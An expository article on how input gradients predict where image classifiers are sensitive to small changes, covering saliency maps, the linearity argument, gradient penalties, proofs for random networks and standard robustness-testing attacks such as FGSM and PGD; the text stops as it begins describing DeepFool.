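# Input gradients as a guide to where a classifier is sensitive to small changes, and where that guide fails

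## What an input gradient is and what it is used to predict

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label, such as "cat" or "7". Its input gradient at an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which a chosen output of the classifier changes as that pixel value rises slightly. People who attack classifiers, usually to test them, use the gradient to choose which pixels to change and in which direction. Others plot the gradient as a picture to explain a classifier's decision, and treat the bright spots as the pixels that matter. Both groups use the gradient at one image to predict what the classifier will do on nearby images.

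### From pixels to a label

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a gray image of *h* by *w* pixels as a vector of *hw* numbers, each between 0 (off) and 1 (full intensity). A colour image has three such numbers per pixel. Image files usually store each number in 8 bits, which allows 256 values. A gray level is one step between neighbouring values, or 1/255 of the full range.

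A neural network puts this vector through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the values from the layer before, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one score per class, the logit. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, worked with a small and typical case: LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits, which takes 784 pixel values (28 by 28) and ends in ten scores, one per digit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

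$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

Two more numbers describe how well the classifier has done on an image whose correct class is $y$. Training minimises the loss, and the usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) writes out in terms of the logits:

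$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) defines the margin as the logit of the correct class minus the highest of the other logits. When the margin is negative, the classifier predicts the wrong label.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. The probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the loss is 0.17 and the margin is 2. If altering the picture changes the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1, the probability of cat falls to 0.35, the loss rises to 1.05, the margin drops to −0.5 and the label becomes dog. The sign of the margin determines whether the label is correct, but the loss does so only outside a certain range. With $K$ classes, a loss below log 2 guarantees a correct label and a loss above log $K$ guarantees a wrong one. Between those values, the label can be correct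 or wrong. For example, a loss of 1.05 would go with a correct label if dog and fox shared the remaining probability equally.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually only slightly, to make a classifier get it wrong. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), people still recognise an altered image as what it was before. Carlini and Wagner call an attack targeted when the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and untargeted when any wrong label will do. NIST traces such attacks to 1988, and to work on spam filters in 2004. Gradients became central in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently used gradient optimisation to find adversarial examples.

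Defining "slightly" requires a measure of the change's size and a limit on that size. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, counts both as part of any statement about robustness. Together they make up the perturbation budget. Carlini and Wagner describe three widely used measures. A limit on the L∞ norm, the largest change to any pixel, lets every pixel change by up to a fixed amount. A limit on the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), allows either many tiny changes or a few bigger ones. A limit on L0 restricts how many pixels may change but not by how much.

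The changes considered are typically small. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the limits used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers trained to withstand attack: a largest pixel change of 8/255, or eight gray levels, for the tiny images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet, and a Euclidean length of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a change of length 0.5 could shift every value by 2.3 gray levels or a single value by half its range. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner got the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 to mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is one gray level.

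Training against such attacks helps but has not removed the problem. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey labels 93.6% of test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, measured when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to eight gray levels, is 75.28%.

### One backward pass for every pixel

Backpropagation computes the derivatives of an output with respect to all the pixel values at once. Estimating them by nudging one value at a time and rerunning the classifier would take 784 extra runs per image for LeNet, and about 150,000 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

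The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) shows how with a function of two inputs,

$$y = \ln(x_1) + x_1 x_2 - \sin(x_2)$$

at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 5$. A forward pass computes the logarithm (0.693), the product (10) and the sine (−0.959), stores them, and combines them into $y$ = 11.652. The backward pass starts at $y$ and works towards the inputs. At each step it multiplies the derivative of $y$ with respect to a later quantity by the derivative of that quantity with respect to an earlier one, and it adds the results wherever an input acts by more than one route. The input $x_1$ acts through the logarithm, which contributes 1/2, and through the product, which contributes 5, so its derivative is 5.5. The input $x_2$ acts through the product, which contributes 2, and through the sine, which contributes −0.284, so its derivative is 1.716. Both numbers come out of the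 same backward pass, and a function with 150,000 inputs would also need just one.

The survey reports that computing the gradient takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function once, and typically two or three times as much; *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives about four to five times. In both estimates, the multiple does not depend on the number of inputs, which is why computing gradients is practical for images. It requires extra memory because the program must keep the intermediate values of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

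Training runs the same procedure to get derivatives with respect to the network's weights. For an input gradient one holds the weights fixed and carries the pass on down to the pixels. Each pass starts from a single output, which may be a logit, a probability, the margin or the loss. Someone who wants the derivatives of all ten of LeNet's outputs, a table of 784 by 10 numbers called the Jacobian, needs ten backward passes. (Papernot and colleagues call this table the "forward derivative", because they compute it layer by layer from the input side.)

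To predict the effect of a planned change, one multiplies each pixel's derivative by the change in that pixel and adds up the products to get the first-order prediction. In the survey's function, the predicted rise in $y$ when $x_1$ goes from 2 to 2.01 is 5.5 × 0.01 = 0.055, and the true rise is 0.05499. When $x_1$ goes from 2 to 4, the predicted rise is 11 and the true rise is 10.69. First-order predictions can be much less accurate for a neural network.

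### Two meanings of "high-gradient region"

Researchers use the phrase "regions where the gradient is high" in two senses that are easy to confuse. A region can be a part of input space, the space in which every possible image is one point. Images in such a region are fragile, meaning that small changes to them change the output a lot. A region can also be a group of pixels within one image that have larger derivatives than the rest, which shows where small changes to that image have more effect on the output.

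The overall size of the gradient helps predict how fragile an image is, and its distribution over the pixels helps predict which pixels to change. Multiplying every derivative by ten would make the output ten times as sensitive to small changes but leave the ranking of the pixels unchanged. An image can be very fragile even if no pixel stands out. If 100 pixels each have a derivative of 1, raising all of them by 0.03 shifts the output by about 3, though no pixel is a better target than the others.

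In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained a network to perfect accuracy on its training set of handwritten digits. They then measured steepness, as the combined size of the derivatives of all the class probabilities, along a closed curve through input space that passed through three of the training digits. The output was far more stable near the training digits than between them. They also found that this measure helps to predict how well a network generalises at individual test images. The result is only suggestive for attacks, because the measure reflects the average effect of random perturbations, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one, and because the networks were all fully connected, without the convolutional layers that LeNet and its successors use.

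The best-known use of sensitive pixels is the saliency map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of an image by their influence on the score of a class. They took the derivative of that class's logit with respect to every pixel value, kept the largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and displayed the result as a picture. They interpreted large values as marking the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most, and expected those pixels to lie on the object. The maps had some success at locating objects. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects, with a network that had not been trained on location labels, and reached an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The winner, which was trained for the task, had an error of 29.9%. However, raw saliency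 maps look noisy, and according to *SmoothGrad* (2017) they only roughly match the areas a person would pick out.

Attackers still use the same map to decide where to use a limited budget. In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) limit the total change across all pixels and cap the change at each one, so that the attacker cannot concentrate it on a few. They compute the average size of the correct logit's derivative at each pixel of the unaltered image, once, and reward the attack for making larger changes at pixels where this value is above average. Comparable attacks without that guidance put 10.6% to 11.3% of their total change into the tenth of pixels with the highest values, close to what an even spread would give. The guided attack put 19.2% to 30.4% there, and it succeeded more often in all ten combinations of robust model and dataset, by 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points.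 Their controls showed that some of this gain came from spreading the change unevenly, but that using the model's gradient to decide where to put it added to the gain. The ranking is therefore informative even on models trained to resist attack. In a separate comparison, a specialised attack for budgets on the total change was still stronger.

### A network with two inputs

Papernot and colleagues explain the link between gradients and adversarial examples with a network small enough to plot. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output, and each neuron applies the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. They trained it on 1,000 samples to compute the logical AND, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise 0. For inputs in between, the correct answer comes from rounding each input first, so 0.8 AND 0.6 is 1, and 0.7 AND 0.3 is 0.

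With the first input held at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raises the network's output from 0.11 to 0.95, an average slope of 14. The output stays between 0 and 1, so it rises by less than 0.11 as the second input goes from 0 to 0.37, an average slope under 0.3, and by at most 0.05 as it goes from 0.43 to 1. Plotted over the whole square of possible inputs, the derivative with respect to the second input forms a sharp ridge with low values on both sides.

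The point (1, 0.43) is an adversarial example because it rounds to (1, 0), for which AND is 0, but the network's output rounds to 1. Such a small step was enough to change the label because the output rises steeply there. The new label is wrong because the network switches near 0.4, while the correct answer switches at 0.5. If the rise were centred on 0.5, the gradient there could be just as large and the change of label would be correct.

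Papernot and colleagues drew three lessons from the example. First, small changes to an input can cause extreme changes in the output. Second, adversarial examples are harder to find in some parts of the input space than in others. The derivative is small when either of the two input values is close to 0, so they expected the search to be harder near (1, 0) than near (1, 0.4). Third, the derivative narrows the search, because an attacker can concentrate on the features of a given input that have large derivatives. The second lesson compares regions of input space and the third compares features of a single input, but they move from one to the other within a few sentences. They later used the third lesson as the basis of an attack on digit images that picks pixels by their derivatives.

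With two inputs, we can plot the derivative everywhere and see the ridge, but we can't do this with 784 inputs, and an attacker has only the derivatives at the current image. At (1, 0), the derivative with respect to the second input is small, and changing that input slightly does have little effect. But raising it by 0.43 takes the output to 0.95, which can't be predicted from the derivative at (1, 0). For which changes to an image, and for which models, does the gradient correctly predict the effect?

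## Why the gradient predicts the effect of a small change

If a classifier's output varies smoothly with the pixel values, its gradient correctly predicts the effect of any small enough change, because a derivative is the rate of change over a vanishingly small step. Given a limit on the size of the change, we can also easily calculate which change is predicted to raise the loss most, and by how much. The same calculation shows how changes too small to see can add up to a large effect in an image with many thousands of pixel values.

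### The best change under each budget

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at an image $x$, and let $\delta$ be a change to the image. The first-order prediction comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its value and derivatives there:

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{L}(x) \approx g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial LassoNet* that the error in this prediction is of the order of the budget squared, provided the gradient changes at a limited rate. Halving a small budget then halves the predicted rise but quarters the bound on the error.

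Suppose the budget limits the largest pixel change to $\varepsilon$. Each pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others, so the attacker can consider the pixels one at a time. The term $g_i \delta_i$ is largest when the pixel value increases by $\varepsilon$ if its derivative is positive, or decreases by $\varepsilon$ if it is negative. The predicted rise is then $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives. A pixel with a tiny derivative changes as much as any other but contributes less to this rise.

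A limit $\varepsilon$ on the Euclidean length of $\delta$ constrains all the pixels together. The product $g \cdot \delta$ equals the length of $g$ times the length of $\delta$ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when $\delta$ has length $\varepsilon$ and points in the same direction as $g$. Each pixel then changes in proportion to its derivative, and the predicted rise is $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of $g$. If the limit is instead on the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, the predicted rise is largest when only the pixel with the largest absolute derivative changes, because a unit of change to any other pixel adds less.

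Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, put all these cases into one formula:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \, \|g\|_*$$

Here $\|g\|_*$ is the dual norm of the gradient, the largest value that $g \cdot \delta$ can reach when $\delta$ has size 1 by the chosen measure. For an image of four pixels with gradient (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1) and a budget of 0.01, the formula gives:

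| Budget of 0.01 on | Best change | Dual norm | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change | (0.01, −0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 4.6 | 0.046 |
| Euclidean length | (0.0094, −0.0031, 0.0016, 0.0003) | 3.2 | 0.032 |
| Total change | (0.01, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.030 |

The three rows allow different amounts of change. The perturbation in the top row has a Euclidean length of 0.02, and an attacker limited to that length could reach 0.064 by changing the first pixel more and the others less.

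The bottom row also shows which pixel to change if the attacker may alter only one. If every pixel may move by the same amount, the best choice is the one with the largest absolute derivative. The equal-movement condition matters in practice because a pixel already at full intensity cannot go higher, however large its derivative.

Now suppose someone moves each of the four pixels by 0.01 but picks each sign by tossing a coin. Each term of the sum is as likely to be positive as negative, so the average predicted effect is zero. A single trial typically gives a rise or fall of about 0.032 (the root mean square). With four pixels, choosing the signs well is therefore only about 1.4 times as effective as choosing them at random.

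The difference is much bigger in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. If all the derivatives have the same absolute size, the effect of aligned changes grows in proportion to the number of values. Random changes mostly cancel, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of that number. The aligned effect is therefore $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388, times the typical random one. Equal sizes give the highest ratio. It would be about 310 if the sizes varied like draws from a normal distribution, and 1 if only one value had a non-zero derivative.

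### The linearity argument

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too close to linear. When Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in 2013, one suggested cause was the opposite, that deep networks are extremely nonlinear.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" begins with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An 8-bit image does not record differences smaller than one gray level, so a classifier should ignore a change smaller than this at every pixel. But if the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have an average absolute size of $m$, an attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by $\varepsilon m n$. This effect grows in proportion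 to $n$ while the limit on each pixel stays the same, so with enough inputs, individually negligible changes add up to a large change in the output.

Goodfellow and colleagues then proposed that the same reasoning applies to deep networks. Designers choose components such as the ReLU, which passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. A perturbation computed from a linear approximation should therefore work on the real network too. Goodfellow's team tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of the form shown in the table's top row. It fooled a maxout network, whose neurons each output the largest of several weighted sums, on 89.4% of handwritten test digits. The changes were visible, since the attack could move each pixel by a quarter of the full range, but the digits stayed legible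 because they are almost purely black and white.

Two further results fit the argument. Training with random noise should do little to protect a network against changes aligned with the gradient, because the noise's expected dot product with any fixed gradient is zero. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with two kinds of random noise, the attack still succeeded 86.2% and 90.4% of the time. Training on examples produced by the attack reduced the error to 17.9%. They also attacked a shallow radial basis function network, which is strongly nonlinear and responds only to inputs near certain stored points. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but with low confidence in its mistakes. However, such models generalise poorly, and attempts to build deeper versions had high training error. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a conflict between making a model easy to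 train and making it resistant to attack.

### How sensitivity grows with image size

The estimate $\varepsilon m n$ grows in proportion to the number of inputs only if the average weight stays the same size, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that it shrinks as inputs are added. When a neuron adds up $d$ inputs with random weights, the typical size of the sum grows with $\sqrt{d}$. To keep signals on the same scale from layer to layer, designers start training with weights whose typical size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The effect of a change aligned with the weights is then proportional to $d \times 1/\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{d}$. Going from a digit image with 784 values to a photograph with 150,528 multiplies the number of inputs by 192, so the predicted increase in sensitivity is about 14-fold, rather than the 192-fold increase predicted when the average weight is assumed constant.

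The corrected effect is still large. Suppose a linear model has 150,528 inputs and derivatives of size 1/388, and its output is typically no larger than about 1. Shifting every pixel by one gray level in the aligned direction changes the output by about 1.5, while shifts with random signs typically change it by 0.004.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth holds for deep networks at the start of training. The derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the logit. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any ReLU on the path is off. Consider a fully connected network with $d$ inputs and two hidden layers of $n_1$ and $n_2$ neurons. There are $n_1 n_2$ paths from a pixel to a logit, and the average square of each contribution is $1/(d\, n_1 n_2)$. The layer widths cancel, so the average squared derivative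 is $1/d$ and a typical derivative is $1/\sqrt{d}$. The same cancellation happens at any depth. It also happens in convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, apart from small effects at the image border.

The proof assumes that each neuron's weights have a mean of zero and a variance of 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron, that weights in different layers are independent, and that weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated. It also assumes that each ReLU is off half of the time, independently of the weights. Standard initialisation satisfies the conditions on the weights by design, and the condition on the ReLUs is usually a good approximation at that point, but training breaks these conditions. The theorems also don't cover networks with residual connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, or average pooling,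 which replaces a block of values with its mean and shrinks the gradient.

To test whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. At each size they trained a network with a very similar structure and the same number of parameters. Accuracy did not depend on image size, but the sum of absolute derivatives on test images grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability rose with it. Strong adversarial training flattened this growth, and accuracy began to fall at about the point where the growth had nearly disappeared. Since the enlarged images contain no new information, the extra vulnerability must come from the networks rather than from harder images.

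On the training images, by contrast, the gradients shrank during training and stopped depending on image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggested that away from the training images, a network tends to return to the large gradients it had before training. Novak and colleagues had likewise found that outputs were more stable near training digits than between them. An average gradient measured on training images can therefore make a network seem less sensitive to small changes than it is on new images.

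### Gradient size and vulnerability after training

The first-order formula implies that networks with larger gradients should be easier to fool. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with networks that all had the same architecture, six convolutional layers and a final fully connected one. They compared six training methods, each at a range of strengths:

- a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values
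- a penalty on its Euclidean length
- training on images altered by one gradient step under a limit on the largest pixel change
- the same under a limit on the Euclidean length
- training on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, here seven, and keeps the result within the budget
- a penalty on the differences between the gradients of the logits

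They then attacked every network with PGD, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 gray levels. They measured a network's vulnerability as the share of images whose label changed. Plotted against the average size of the loss gradient, the networks from all six methods fell almost on a single curve, so a network's average gradient predicted its vulnerability fairly accurately regardless of how it had been trained. Other attacks, including single gradient steps, changed the scale of the curve but not its general shape. Since PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and can exploit curvature, the result is good evidence that the first-order effect accounts for much of the vulnerability to changes of this size.

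But the budget was small, about a sixth of the eight gray levels that RobustBench allows for CIFAR-10. The curve also relates averages over whole test sets, so it does not show that the gradient identifies the fragile images within a test set. And the first-order prediction was too low. In the networks for enlarged images, the loss rose about twice as much as predicted, because the average gradient at the original image was only about half its average size between that image and its altered version.

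In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured the sum of the loss gradient's absolute values on each of 10,000 ImageNet images for publicly available models. For the base-size Swin Transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, the average was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. The adversarially trained model averaged 11 on images where a ten-step attack failed and 76 where it succeeded. Part of that gap may reflect low confidence rather than steepness, because the loss gradient tends to be larger when the correct class already has a low probability.

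### Penalising the gradient as a form of adversarial training

If large gradients make a network vulnerable, training could penalise them directly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, for small budgets, this amounts to adversarial training. Suppose training minimises the average of the loss on the original image and the loss on the image with the best first-order change, $\delta^*$. Substituting the predicted rise gives

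$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathcal{L}(x) + \mathcal{L}(x+\delta^*)\big] \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|g\|_*$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the gradient. Training on fast gradient sign examples corresponds to penalising the sum of absolute derivatives, and training on Euclidean steps to penalising the gradient's Euclidean length, a method Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve generalisation. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each penalty produced almost the same gradients, vulnerability and accuracy as the matching form of adversarial training.

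Evidence on harder tasks was mixed for years. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) said that gradient penalties had not matched multi-step adversarial training, but reported competitive results from a version that uses less computation and estimates the penalty from differences between nearby points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues still judged that no earlier work had been competitive on ImageNet. They trained a Swin Transformer with a penalty on the sum of absolute derivatives, using only unaltered images, and compared it with the best adversarial training method of the time. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to four gray levels, the penalised model had a robust accuracy of 51.58%, compared with 56.12% for the adversarially trained model, and took about 60% as much computation to train.

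The gap depended on the budget in the way the approximation suggests. It was 0.42 percentage points at one gray level, 1.18 at two and 4.54 at four. (The adversarially trained model had practised on changes of four gray levels, so one trained for smaller changes might have kept a larger lead there.)

The method also depended on smooth components. After Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with smooth alternatives, it trained well with the penalty and was about as robust as it was with adversarial training. With ReLUs, its ordinary accuracy fell sharply and its robust accuracy barely rose. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off, so a small gradient at the image does not guarantee small gradients nearby. The penalty did work on the CIFAR-10 networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, which also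 used ReLUs, but the attack budget there was about a third as large, which may explain the difference.

### Proofs for random networks

For networks with random weights, mathematicians have proved that one small step along the gradient is enough to change the label. These results concern classifiers with two classes and a single output, whose sign determines the label. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, considered an input with $d$ values of typical size 1, which therefore has a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{d}$. They showed that three things are very likely:

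- the output is at most about 1 in size
- the gradient has a length of about 1
- the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$

A step of constant length along the gradient if the output is negative, or against it if the output is positive, therefore moves the output past zero. Up to a constant factor, the step is $1/\sqrt{d}$ as long as the input, or about 1/388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

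The output of a network with random weights starts out small because the input's many contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. The contributions from a step along the gradient all have the same sign, so they add up. Bubeck and colleagues presented their theorems as confirmation of the linearity argument. In simulations with one hidden layer, the gradient step changed the output's sign in every case once the input dimension and the number of neurons both exceeded 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly but had to be larger.

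Later work extended the result to more realistic network designs. Bubeck and colleagues had already removed an earlier requirement that the network have far fewer neurons than inputs. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved the result for any fixed number of layers. A ReLU network's gradient has jumps, but in a wide network they are too small compared with the gradient itself to affect the result. They also showed that a random network whose depth grows fast enough with the input dimension computes an almost constant function, and so has no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) removed the remaining conditions on width for fully connected networks.

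Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, took longer to analyze because they reuse the same weights across the image and so contain less randomness. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional ReLU networks of any constant depth. It did not show how to find them, and its bound on their distance from the original input was larger than necessary.

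Daniely and Mehalel filled both gaps in February 2026, in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They proved that a single gradient step of constant length changes the label with probability at least 95%. For a typical input, this step is again about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length. That is essentially the shortest possible, since even a random linear function requires a change of that order.

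The core of their proof fits in a few lines. With high probability, the output is at most $a$ in size, the gradient at the input has a length of at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. The gradient's length therefore stays above $2C/3$ throughout that neighbourhood. Following it downhill for a distance of $2a/C$ lowers the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$$

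This is more than $a$, so a positive output becomes negative. This argument covers only a path that follows the gradient as it changes direction, but a more technical version covers the single straight step. The theorem requires a constant number of layers, channel counts that do not grow much from one layer to the next, and smooth activation functions. Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to work for ReLUs but have not proved it.

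### What the proofs leave open about trained networks

A trained network's weights are not random, so none of these theorems applies to it directly. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks that start from random weights stay nearly linear after training.

In "lazy" training, a very wide network learns while each neuron's weights stay close to their starting values. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved that for two-layer ReLU networks trained this way, a single short gradient step on almost any input changes the label the network gives it, even if the network classifies unaltered data well.

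The theorem requires a width of at least $d^{2.4}$ neurons and at most a constant times $\exp(d^{0.24})$. If that constant is 1, no width satisfies both conditions until the input has about three million values, so the guarantee may not apply to images of ordinary size. Wang and colleagues still found in experiments that steps of the predicted size fooled trained networks. They also found that robust accuracy rose as they let the weights move further from their starting values, so ordinary training may move the weights too far for the theorem to hold.

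*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) does not assume that the weights stay near their starting point. It studies two-layer ReLU networks trained to completion on a small set of nearly unrelated examples. It proves that a network exists that classifies all the examples correctly and can be fooled only by changes about as long as the inputs, but that training leads to networks that much smaller changes can fool. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) found that choosing a different width does not avoid the problem. These results explain why training can produce fragile networks, but they are less informative about the gradient as a guide. The perturbation in the 2022 proof is a weighted sum of the training examples, is the same for every input except for its sign, and is found without using the input gradient.

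For deep networks trained in the usual way, the evidence that following the gradient leads to adversarial examples is experimental, and it includes exceptions. As Bubeck and colleagues note, adversarial training with single gradient steps produced networks that were fairly robust to such steps. Madry and colleagues found in 2018 that attacks with several steps still made these networks misclassify images. Adversarial examples existed within the allowed size of change, but one step along the gradient at the original image often failed to reach them.

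## How attacks use the sign, direction and size of the gradient

An attack based on a first-order prediction computes the gradient, makes the change with the largest predicted effect and checks whether the label is now wrong. Four standard attacks build on this step, but they differ in how much of the gradient they use. In their usual form, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent need only the sign of each derivative. DeepFool also uses the gradient's direction and length, which determine how far it moves the image. Only the Jacobian-based saliency map attack uses the sizes of individual derivatives to decide which pixels to change.

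### One step by sign

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the image $x$, and the sign function gives 1 for a positive derivative, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A gradient of (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1) and a gradient of (0.1, −3, 20, 1) therefore lead to the same change. The attacker picks $\varepsilon$ in advance, so the size of the gradient affects neither which pixels move nor how far. (The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of attack code, prints the formula without the sign function. That would be a different attack, in which each pixel moves in proportion to its derivative.)

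For a linear model with two classes, this step is exactly the most damaging change within the budget. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* illustrates the point with logistic regression, a linear model that here had to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The other original results are for models with ten classes, tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10:

| Classifier | Images | $\varepsilon$ | Error after attack | Average confidence |
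|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model had an error of 1.6% before the attack. The two budgets are on different scales because Goodfellow and colleagues rescaled the CIFAR-10 images to a standard deviation of about 0.5. A change of 0.1 is a fifth of that deviation and doesn't convert directly into gray levels.

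The attack moves the image in one direction, and a larger $\varepsilon$ only moves it further in that direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) observed in *DeepFool* that, on some datasets, the attack failed to fool the classifier on some images even with a very large $\varepsilon$.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes the gradient again after each small step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it from a random point within the budget and then repeat the update

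$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(g^{t})\big)$$

where $g^t$ is the gradient of the loss at the current image $x^t$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest image within the budget. If the budget limits the largest pixel change, this just means resetting any pixel that has moved too far to the edge of its permitted range.

When the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) uses the gradient divided by its own length instead of the signs. This keeps the relative sizes of the derivatives and removes only their overall size. The sign version ignores sizes at every step, but over several steps it can still move some pixels farther than others, because a pixel whose derivative keeps changing sign moves back and forth.

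The gain from recomputing the gradient is clearest on networks that already resist a single step. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples and attacked it by changing each pixel by up to eight gray levels. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On an MNIST network trained in the same way, with $\varepsilon$ = 0.3, accuracy was 95.6% under the single step, 93.2% under forty steps of 0.01, and 89.3% under a hundred steps with twenty random starting points. On an ordinary MNIST network, more steps could lower accuracy only slightly further, because the single step had already cut it from 99.2% to 6.4%.

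The gradient usually turns only slightly from one step to the next. Ilyas and colleagues followed PGD attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using estimated gradients to choose the steps, and found that the true gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, or an angle of about 26 degrees. Over many steps, these turns can add up. Mądry and colleagues found some successful perturbations that had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image. To first order, these perturbations should have lowered the loss, so no single gradient step from the original image would have gone in their direction. Perturbations also aligned less closely with the original gradient as the budget grew.

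Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, although the perturbations were far apart and nearly at right angles. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses. Their evidence came from repeated runs of one method, and they accepted that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

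### The nearest boundary

The two sign attacks try to raise the loss without exceeding a fixed limit on the size of the change. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label, so the size of the change is part of its result.

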